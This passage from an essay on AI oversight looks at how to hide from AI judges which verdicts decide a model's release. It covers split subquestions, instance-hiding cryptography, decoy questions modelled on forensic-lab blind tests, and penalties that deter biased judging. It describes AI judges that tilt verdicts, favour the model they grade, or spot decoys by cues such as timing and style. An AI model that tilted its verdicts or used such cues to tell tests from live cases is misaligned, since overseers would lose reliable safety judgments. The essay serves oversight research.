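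His remedies would make it harder for an overseer to hide what the verdict will decide. For the discursive dilemma, he would tell jurors who answer "no" to one question to answer "no" to all the later ones, which requires each juror to see the whole list. For the lottery paradox, he would also ask the jury which side should win. Critics he cites object that jurors would then choose an outcome first and shape their findings to fit it, which is what the overseer split the question to prevent.

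Iuliano also considers asking jurors how sure they are of each finding, but rejects this because people are bad at putting numbers on their beliefs. The idea is more promising with AI judges, since an overseer can check a model's probabilities against known answers. But the overseer can multiply the probabilities from separate judges only if the findings are independent. If two findings each have a 60% probability, the probability that both are true could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and estimating it requires considering the findings together.

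An overseer might not mind the contradiction as much as a court does. Iuliano thinks the jurors' view of the outcome should prevail, while an overseer wants to know what M's replies contain. Suppose each of three judges is right about each finding 80% of the time, independently. If both findings are true, a separate majority vote on each finding gives the right result 80% of the time, while a single majority vote on whether both are true gives it 70% of the time. If only one finding is true, the separate votes wrongly find both true 9% of the time, and the single vote does so 7% of the time. The overseer would probably accept a few more false alarms to catch more harmful replies.

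### Whoever writes the subquestions knows the stakes

Splitting the question hides the stakes from the judges, but someone still has to write the subquestions and the rule that combines them. Iuliano notes that American courts have fairly wide discretion over what a special verdict asks. In the running example, the choice of subquestions could determine whether the overseer releases M.

Suppose M gave five plainly harmful replies and ten arguable ones, and all ten arguable replies were to swapped requests. Asking whether the two organisms are the same excludes those ten and leaves a count of 5, while a list of subquestions without that one could give 15. The overseer would release M at 5 and hold it back at 15, even if every judge answered perfectly.

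The choice needn't look suspicious, because there are respectable reasons both for excluding the swapped replies and for including them. Someone who wanted M released could sincerely find the reasons for excluding them more convincing. Even a redundant extra question would help M, because it gives one more judge a chance to say "no" by mistake. Adding a sixth question with 95% reliability lowers the share of harmful replies that count from 77% to 74%.

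The overseer can limit this by fixing the questions and the rule before anyone reads M's replies, and by sealing a copy so that nobody can change them unnoticed. Testing them on replies from older models would also help, because it shows how the rule treats unclear cases without showing whether M would pass. But the author still knows that the list is for a release decision, and may know M well enough to guess which conditions it would fail.

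### Judges that see only part of the material

Subquestions reveal least when the judges answering them never see the full reply. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) tested what happens when a judge has to decide from extracted evidence alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 compared 1,500 pairs of answers, drawn equally from three public datasets, for which people had already recorded a preference. Each model judged every pair in both orders under four procedures, making 24,000 judgments in total.

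Under the standard procedure, the judge model saw both answers, explained its reasoning and chose one or declared a tie. The structured procedure also made it list criteria and evidence before choosing. With "evidence lock", the model recorded the strengths and errors of both answers in one call, without choosing, then chose in another call using only that record. With "pointwise lock", it assessed each answer in a separate call and compared the assessments in a third.

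| Procedure | Agreement with people, Sonnet 4.5 | Agreement with people, GPT-5 | Tokens per judgment, Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 75.3% | 75.8% | 1,279 |
| Structured | 76.0% | 75.6% | 1,864 |
| Evidence lock | 71.7% | 70.0% | 4,183 |
| Pointwise lock | 67.3% | 69.2% | 6,825 |

Writing out the evidence did not lower agreement while the judge could still see the answers. When a new call had only the written record, agreement was lower than with the structured procedure, by 4.3 points for Sonnet 4.5 (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.7) and 5.6 points for GPT-5 (4.2 to 7.0). Both locked procedures did worse than standard judging on all three datasets.

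The most likely reason is that the record omits something important. Singh had a separate model compare Sonnet 4.5's explanations with those of the human raters. Sonnet's explanations mentioned the criterion that had decided the raters' verdict 73.4% of the time under standard judging, 65.2% with evidence lock and 62.1% with pointwise lock. In the running example, a list of steps might leave out the one temperature that makes a procedure work, and the judge checking the list could not tell that it was missing.

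But the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. As Singh acknowledges, evidence lock also adds a call and separates gathering the evidence from deciding. Singh recommends a comparison with a final call that sees both the record and the original answers, but did not test it. Some of the drop may also come from ties. People had preferred one answer in every pair, so a judge that declared a tie because it had too little information could not agree with them.

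With evidence lock, swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict in 18.9% of pairs for Sonnet 4.5 and 15.9% for GPT-5, up from 10.9% and 8.3% under standard judging. Singh treats the increase as greater sensitivity to order, but some of those verdicts might have changed even if the order had stayed the same. Neither model could run without some randomness, and a verdict that takes two calls has more chances to vary.

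Splitting the questions seems to do much less harm than withholding the material. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two models judge answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria, with either one criterion per call or the whole list in one call. The judge saw the full answer in both cases. Two small models wrote the answers, so there were eight comparisons across the two judges, two subjects and two answering models.

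Judging all the criteria together was less accurate in seven of the eight, and repeated calls agreed less often in seven. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, also marked criteria as met more often, and this increase was larger for criteria near the beginning and middle of the list than for those near the end. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

Asking the questions separately therefore seems to make each answer more reliable, and it also keeps a judge from seeing the whole list. The evidence is weaker for the judges an overseer would use, because both judges tested were small and the larger one was less affected. The correct labels also came from a majority of three stronger models rather than from people.

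The benefits were less consistent when Zhang and colleagues used the verdicts as rewards to train the two small models. Judging all the criteria together gave a better result in only 6 of 16 comparisons. When they trained a larger model, each arrangement did better on two tests.

Together, the two experiments favor asking separate questions while showing every judge the full reply. But most of the judges realize from the full reply that they are taking part in a safety test.

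### Where exact hiding is possible

Cryptographers have proved that it is possible to split certain questions so that no respondent learns anything about the original except its length. *On Hiding Information from an Oracle* (Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian, 1989) describes one player who wants to know *f*(*x*) but can't compute it, and another who can compute *f* for any input. An instance-hiding scheme lets the first player get the answer without revealing *x*.

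A linear function shows how it works. Suppose two respondents know that *f*(*x*) = 4*x* + 3, and the asker knows only that the function is linear. All arithmetic is modulo 11, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 11. The asker's secret is *x* = 5.

1. The asker picks a random number *c* from 0 to 10, say 7.
2. One respondent receives *x* + *c*, which is 12, or 1 modulo 11. The other receives *x* + 2*c*, which is 19, or 8.
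3. They reply with *f*(1) = 7 and *f*(8) = 35, or 2.
4. The asker doubles the first reply and subtracts the other, which gives 12, or 1.

That is correct, because *f*(5) = 23, which is also 1 modulo 11. The method works because *x*, *x* + *c* and *x* + 2*c* are equally spaced, so a linear function changes by the same amount at each step.

Neither respondent learns anything about *x* on its own, because *c* is random and each is equally likely to receive any number from 0 to 10, whatever the secret is. The total variation distance between what a respondent sees for one secret and for another is zero, so the upper bound on any shift in its answers is also zero. But if the two compare what they received, they can recover *x* by doubling 1 and subtracting 8 to get −6, which is 5 modulo 11.

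Beaver and Feigenbaum extended the method to every yes-or-no function of *n* bits, using *n* + 1 respondents. Feigenbaum and Fortnow explain in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* that any such function agrees with a polynomial of degree at most *n* when every input is 0 or 1. For example, "both bits are 1" becomes *x*₁*x*₂. The asker adds random multiples to the inputs as before, and recovers the answer by fitting a polynomial to the replies. Determining a polynomial of degree *d* takes *d* + 1 points, which is why the linear function needed two respondents.

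The number of respondents soon becomes impractical. A question of 1,000 bits, or about twenty words of ordinary text, would need 1,001 respondents, all with unlimited computing power. *Security with Low Communication Overhead*, by Beaver, Feigenbaum and colleagues, reduced the number to roughly *n*/log *n* for a question of *n* bits, or about 100 here. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) reports that two are enough if they can't coordinate, even before the questions arrive. Copies of a single model would hardly meet that condition, since they share everything they learned in training.

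The asker also needs a reason to trust the answers. Beaver, Feigenbaum and Shoup (1991), in *Hiding Instances in Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, note that the basic scheme gives no evidence that the respondents computed *f* correctly. They describe a version that provides this evidence for a large class of functions, but it uses 2(*n* + 1) respondents. An overseer worried about biased judges would presumably want that version.

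With only one respondent, exact hiding is probably impossible for many important problems. Abadi and colleagues proved that an asker with ordinary computing power can't hide everything about *x* except its length if *f* is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof assumes that the "polynomial hierarchy", a series of classes of increasingly hard problems, doesn't collapse at its third level, meaning that the higher levels contain problems the third doesn't. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Hiding part of *x* is sometimes easier, and *Secure Circuit Evaluation* notes that Abadi and colleagues found functions for which the asker can conceal some important information.

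Fortnow and Szegedy showed in *On the Power of Two-Local Random Reductions* that, under the same assumption, even two respondents who each answer one question with "yes" or "no" are not enough for an NP-hard problem. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved a similar limit for schemes that turn one instance of an NP-complete problem into many random instances of the same problem, all chosen before any are answered.

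Their proof shows why perfect hiding is so hard to achieve. If the random instances look the same whatever the original was, a fixed share of them have solutions, and somebody could write that share down beforehand. A prover could then convince a skeptic that the original has no solution by producing solutions for about that share of the random instances. If it passed off many solvable instances as unsolvable, its total would fall short. This would give a quick way to check that a problem has no solution, and the hierarchy would collapse.

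None of these theorems applies directly to a question in ordinary language, so the comparison with an oversight protocol is only an analogy. Instance hiding works because the asker can add a random number to *x* and still calculate *f*(*x*) from the replies. Nobody knows how to randomly alter a reply about pathogens so that the asker can work out the verdict on the original from the verdicts on the altered versions. Rewriting the pathogen request as one for yogurt failed for this reason.

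## Mixing in decoy questions

When an overseer can't remove enough cues from a question by rewording or splitting it, the remaining option is to mix live questions, whose verdicts will be acted on, with decoys that have no effect on any decision. The judge may well infer that a count of harmful replies could decide a release, but it can't tell whether this particular count will.

### One live question among *k* decoys

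If the overseer mixes in *k* decoys for each live question and the judge can't tell them apart, each question has a 1/(*k* + 1) chance of being live from the judge's point of view. That is 10% with nine decoys and 1% with 99.

One distinguishing cue can undo this. If the phrase "safe enough" appears in 80% of live questions and 5% of decoys, as in the earlier example, seeing it raises a judge's estimate from 10% to 64% despite the nine decoys. In general, if a cue is *r* times as common in live questions as in decoys, a question containing it is live with probability

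*r*/(*r* + *k*).

Here *r* is 16, so the overseer would need 144 decoys per live question, not nine, to bring the estimate back to 10%. If the cue never appears in a decoy, no number of decoys will help, because every question that contains it is live.

A cue that exposes some of the decoys does much less damage than one that exposes a live question. Suppose a judge recognises 6% of decoys and never mistakes a live question for a decoy. With ten decoys per live question, 9.4 go unrecognised on average, and the chance that a question not recognised as a decoy is live rises only from 9.1% to 9.6%.

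### Test cases planted in a crime laboratory

Forensic laboratories have tried something similar on human experts. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police, checks its own work by planting invented cases among the real ones. Its quality staff make up a suspect and an address, create a case number in the police records system, and hand in the evidence at the police property room.

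Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, analysts completed 901 planted cases and recognised 51. Excluding 40 repeat examinations that the examiners knew were part of the program, they recognised 51 of 861, or about 6%. Analysts recognised 11% of the planted cases in the drugs section, 3% in toxicology and 1% in fingerprint comparison. They had a reason to look for planted cases, since the laboratory gave a gift card for each correct identification and charged a dollar for each wrong one. The published results don't include how many real cases analysts reported as tests, so we can't know how well they could tell the two kinds apart.

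The planted cases that analysts did recognise show what a decoy has to match.

| Feature to match | What gave planted cases away in Houston | Equivalent for model M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic | Drugs unlike those usually seized in the city | Decoys about explosives, live questions about pathogens |
| Difficulty | Fingerprints that were "too good" | Decoys with no arguable replies |
| Form | Neat handwriting and unusual packaging | A different template or file format |
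| Timing | Kits with consecutive case numbers, submitted together | Live questions only in the weeks before a launch |
| Source | A gun from the laboratory's own collection | Replies in the style of a well-known older model |

The laboratory dealt with most of these problems as they came up. Staff wrote with their other hand, used drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy, and gave similar samples to analysts who didn't sit near each other. They could have done little about the examiner who correctly suspected that a case was a test because the gun "smelled familiar", even though she had never examined that gun before.

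Timing would probably be the hardest feature for an AI developer to match. Suppose an overseer has 52 live questions and 520 decoys in a year, so one question in eleven is live. If the decoys arrive at ten a week but the live questions all fall in four launch weeks, each of those weeks will have 13 live questions and ten decoys. A judge that knows the launch schedule can then infer that a question in a launch week has a 57% chance of being live.

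AI judges may also be harder to fool than forensic analysts. In the experiment where twelve models rated whether transcripts were tests or ordinary use, even the weakest model gave the test transcript the higher rating in about three out of four pairs. Nobody had designed those tests to pass for ordinary use, so well-matched decoys should be harder to spot. But a model may have read many published test sets in training, which is a good reason to keep decoys unpublished.

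### Fake searches

People have also tried to hide their web searches among fake ones, with worse results. TrackMeNot is a browser extension released in 2006, after AOL disclosed the searches of about 650,000 users. It sends search engines a stream of automatic searches to keep them from building an accurate profile of the user. The paper *TrackMeNot* (2011) reports that the early versions were simple and gave no strong guarantee of privacy.

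Peddinti and Saxena, in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, simulated a month of TrackMeNot use for 60 of the AOL users. They trained standard classifiers on each user's searches from the previous two months and on a sample of the extension's fake searches. The classifiers identified 48.88% of the real searches on average and misclassified 0.02% of the fakes as real.

Both averages look too favorable to the classifiers. The 48.88% comes from taking the best of several classifiers, and the corresponding error rate on fake searches averages about 0.08%. The 48.88% average also includes ten users whose searches were supposedly identified more than 99.9% of the time, although the text mentions only about six users above 80%. Without those ten, the average is 39%. Even so, a search the classifiers flagged as real very likely was.

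Sending more fakes did not hide the real searches any better. Peddinti and Saxena simulated one user at five settings, up to ten fakes a minute, and the best classifier found 56.25% of the real searches at every setting. It recognised words typical of that user, and adding fakes doesn't make those words harder to recognise. More fakes can make the flagged searches less reliable, because even a low error rate produces many false alarms if there are enough fakes. *SimAttack* (2016) tested a different attack and also found that adding fakes didn't change the share of real searches identified, but increased the share of flagged searches that were fake.

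Al-Rfou', Jannen and Patwardhan (2012), in *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, tried to identify real searches without using the user's history. People tend to search for related things within a short time, while TrackMeNot picked each fake at random from a list of 100 to 200. The researchers therefore grouped searches by meaning and guessed that the largest group was real. In two samples that each covered a single day, every search in the largest group was real, although the group contained only 15% and 25% of the user's searches. In the largest sample, 600 searches over several days, only one in eight flagged searches was real because the fakes had formed groups of their own. Four samples from a handful of users don't establish a reliable rate, but they show that a set of decoys can fail even if each one looks convincing. Live questions about M would probably arrive as a related series, so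 the decoys should too.

The closest test of the 1/(*k* + 1) promise uses another tool, GooPIR, which sends each real search together with a fixed number of fakes. With seven fakes, an attacker who guessed at random would be right 12.5% of the time. The attack in *SimAttack* compared each search with the user's past searches, chose the most similar, and was right 50.6% of the time. With only 5% of the user's history to compare against, it was right 19.3% of the time. A judge model that has seen an overseer's earlier live questions could try to pick out the real question in much the same way.

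*Web Privacy* (Houssiau et al.) cites a review that found flaws in every decoy-query tool it evaluated. These tools all predate language models that could write convincing decoys, so their record may understate what an overseer could do now.

A more recent experiment used a language model to write the decoys. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied AI agents that visit 70 to 140 websites to research a question. An internet provider can see which sites an agent visits and try to reconstruct the question. As a defense, the researchers had the agent research decoy questions at the same time. The decoys covered related topics but had a different purpose. For example, they paired a question about recognising depression in a friend with one about whether yoga or meditation is better for sleep.

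Another model scored how well each reconstruction matched the real question. The average score was 0.415 without decoys, 0.190 with one, 0.210 with three and 0.175 with five, so nearly all of the drop came with the first decoy. If the observer had reconstructed one of the questions at random and earned nothing for reconstructing a decoy, the scores with one, three and five decoys would have been about 0.21, 0.10 and 0.07. The actual score with one decoy was close to this prediction, but the score with five was much higher than predicted. Because the decoys were on related topics, an observer who reconstructed one might still have earned some credit, so the scores may understate the benefit of the later decoys.

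The observer scored higher when Jeong and colleagues shuffled all the visited sites together than when they left each question's sites in order. They intended the shuffling as a stronger defense and don't explain the result. The experiment also tests an outsider who is trying to work out the question, whereas a judge already knows the question and is trying to work out whether anybody will act on the answer.

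### A judge that answers as if every question were live

Even perfect decoys may have no effect on a judge that cares only about outcomes. Such a judge can reason that its answer to a decoy has no consequences, so it loses nothing by answering every question as though it were live. A voter who votes as though the election were tied reasons the same way, because one vote changes the result only in a tie.

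The overseer can change the calculation by making wrong answers on decoys costly. Let *p* be the chance that a question is live, *G* what the judge gains by tilting a live verdict, and *C* what it loses by giving a wrong answer on a decoy. Tilting is worthwhile if

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

With *k* decoys per live question, this becomes *G* > *kC*, because a judge that tilts all *k* + 1 answers gains *G* once and loses *C* *k* times. If *G* is 10 and *C* is 1, the overseer needs more than ten decoys per live question. If *C* is zero, no number of decoys is enough, because the judge still gains *G* on the live question and loses nothing on the decoys.

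A cue raises the number of decoys needed in proportion to how much more common it is in live questions than in decoys. If "safe enough" is 16 times as common in live questions, a judge that sees the phrase will find tilting worthwhile unless there are more than 160 decoys per live question. Houston's planted cases make up about 5% of the laboratory's work, or one for every 19 real cases. To deter tilting, an analyst would have to lose more than 19 times as much from a wrong answer on a planted case as the analyst could gain by tilting a real one. But the laboratory planted cases to check its quality, and 5% may be enough for that purpose.

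For a human judge, the penalty could be lower pay or the loss of the job. For an AI judge, it could be a lower reward in training or replacement by another model, if the judge minds either. But the overseer doesn't know *G*. A judge that believed M's release would kill thousands of people might accept any penalty to prevent it.

Most of the AI judges in the experiments on stated stakes probably weren't making a calculation like this. They shifted their verdicts by a point or two, and Claude models wrote that they were ignoring the bet even though it moved their estimates. Nobody seems to have tested whether a bias of that kind shrinks as *p* falls or appears whenever stakes are conceivable.

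### Known answers

To penalise wrong answers, the overseer has to know the right ones, and the decoys have to be questions that a biased judge would get wrong. If a batch contains only flat refusals and complete recipes, the right answers are too obvious for bias to change the verdicts, so *C* is effectively zero however harsh the penalty. The decoys need arguable replies that the overseer has already decided how to judge. The swapped requests could serve, for example, once there is a ruling on whether they count.

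*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Houston laboratory's firearms section has dealt with a similar problem. Staff fire bullets from known guns and, where necessary, mark them in ultraviolet ink that the examiners won't see, so they know afterwards which gun fired each bullet. They deliberately include hard cases, such as bullets from Glocks, which tend to leave poor marks.

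In 51 planted cases, the examiners never matched bullets or cartridge cases from different guns and never ruled out a true match. But they called 225 (43%) of the 529 comparisons that had a definite answer "inconclusive". (The paper gives 40.3% because it also counts fragments that nobody could have compared.) For items from different guns, the figure was 74%. The laboratory doesn't count an inconclusive result as an error, which is reasonable when a bullet is badly damaged.

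If an overseer copied that rule, a judge biased toward releasing M could answer "unclear" for every arguable reply it judged harmful and never be penalized. The overseer could instead ask for the probability that a reply is harmful and, on decoys, penalize the judge by the square of the difference between its answer and the right one. If the reply is harmful, the penalty is 0.25 for answering 50% and 0.01 for answering 90%. The judge then minimizes its expected penalty on decoys by giving its honest probability.

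The recorded answer to a decoy question can be wrong. An analyst in Houston reported methamphetamine and cocaine in a planted sample that should have contained only cocaine. The quality staff had contaminated the sample while preparing it, so the analyst was right. In the firearms section, the true answer for 12 comparisons was lost because staff hadn't marked the bullets or the ink had rubbed off. A judge penalised for a correct answer would learn to predict the overseer's mistakes, so somebody should recheck the recorded answer before imposing a penalty.

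Decoys with known answers are useful even if they don't deter anyone. A judge that can't tell decoys from live questions has to treat them alike, so the overseer can use its error rate on decoys to estimate its error rate on live questions. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the harmful replies in the decoys and never flags a harmless one. If it then reports eight harmful replies from M, the true number is probably about ten, which is over the limit. The overseer can make this correction whether the judge is scheming or just lenient by habit.

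The correction is accurate only to the extent that the decoys match the live questions, particularly in the share of arguable replies. It also takes many decoys. The overseer would need about 300 arguable replies with settled answers to distinguish a judge that gets 15% of arguable replies wrong from one that gets the usual 10% wrong (for 80% power at the 5% significance level).

### Hiding which answer leads to release

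An overseer can also remove the gain from tilting by hiding the direction of the stakes. Suppose that "yes" leads to a release in some live cases and blocks one in others, and that the judge puts the chance of the first kind at *q*. If the stakes are equally large both ways, a judge that wants releases gains *G* with probability *q* by tilting toward "yes" and loses *G* otherwise. Its expected gain on each question, before any penalty, is

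*p*(2*q* − 1)*G*.

When *q* is one half, this is zero whatever *p* and *G* are, so even a tiny penalty on decoys makes tilting a net loss on average. Partial balance also reduces the number of decoys needed. With *G* = 10, *C* = 1 and *q* = 0.6, deterring tilting takes more than two decoys per live question, compared with more than ten when the judge knows the direction.

The overseer can't balance the cases by making harmful help a reason to release a model. Instead, the overseer can show the judge two sets of replies, one from M and one from the model it would replace, and toss a coin to decide which set to call A. The judge says which set contains more harmful help. The answer "A" counts against M if set A is M's, and in M's favor if set B is M's, so a judge biased toward releasing M can't tell which answer favors M. This comparison shows whether M is worse than its predecessor, but not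 whether M is within the limit of eight. It also depends on the judge not recognising M's style. If the judge can pick out M with 90% confidence, the overseer needs more than eight decoys per live question, nearly as many as without balancing.

Mixing in other kinds of question is less reliable, because the judge could infer from the topic whether "yes" counts for or against release. For example, the overseer could ask whether replies give correct instructions, both for pathogen requests, where "yes" counts against release, and for a school chemistry assistant, where "yes" counts in favor. Mixing can hide which way "yes" counts only if the questions look alike.

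The cases also have to balance for whatever the judge cares about, which might not be M's release. Suppose the overseer asks for a count of harmful replies from one unnamed system, which is M half the time and the older model the other half. A high count for M blocks M's release, and a high count for the older model speeds up M's release. A judge that wants M released therefore gains nothing on average by reporting a low count. But some AI judges seem reluctant to harm whichever system they are grading, and a low count helps that system in both cases.

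Balancing may fail altogether for a judge that becomes lenient whenever anything depends on its verdict. Gupta and colleagues' judges may have been of this kind, since they were more lenient on average after all three notes, though favoritism toward the graded model would also explain the results. Such a judge reacts to the mere mention of consequences without working out which answer would serve its goals, so hiding which answer leads to which outcome won't stop it. Over many balanced cases, its undercounting would cause roughly as many wrong releases as wrong refusals, so the overall release rate might look normal, but M's own count would still be too low. For such a judge, it would be better to measure the undercount on decoys and correct for it.

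### Telling the judge, and the cost

An overseer can use decoys without deceiving the judge. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) announced in a press release that analysts in five of its sections did not know whether they were working on a real case or a test. Blinding still works after such an announcement, because knowing that tests exist doesn't reveal which cases are tests. The overseer can also disclose the ratio of decoys to real questions, and probably should, since a judge that isn't told may assume that most of its questions are real.

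Disclosing the decoys might even reduce bias directly, as the note about an evaluation did for Claude Opus 4.7 in the Donation Bet. That note would be false in a live protocol, but with ten decoys per live question the overseer can truthfully say that about 91% of the questions are tests with known answers. The 9% that are live might still bring the bias back, so the overseer would have to test this too.

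People also seem to work differently when they know they are taking a test. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors, of both kinds, on test samples disguised as routine work than on declared ones. A judge that knows any question could be a test has reason to answer every question carefully. But a human judge who knows that ten questions in eleven are decoys may lose interest, and would spend only about 44 minutes of an eight-hour day on real ones.

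Decoys can be expensive. Ten decoy batches the size of M's 400 replies would add 4,000 replies, and somebody would have to decide the right answer for each. The judge would have to give 4,400 verdicts, compared with 2,000 if the question were split into five instead. Doing both would take 22,000 verdicts. The extra verdicts are probably affordable with an AI judge, but labelling the decoys would cost more.

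Planting ten decoys for each real case is not feasible with human experts and physical evidence. Houston's toxicology section aimed for 14 planted cases a month and would have needed about 2,800 to reach that ratio. Its first 400 blood tubes alone cost about $16,000, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that even a program at the 5% rate needs at least two full-time staff.

An overseer of AI judges can spread out the work of making decoys by reusing them, because a fresh copy of the judge has no memory of earlier questions. A laboratory can't easily reuse a blood sample this way. But if the decoys or the judge's transcripts end up in a later model's training data, that model may recognise every decoy and treat any unfamiliar question as live.
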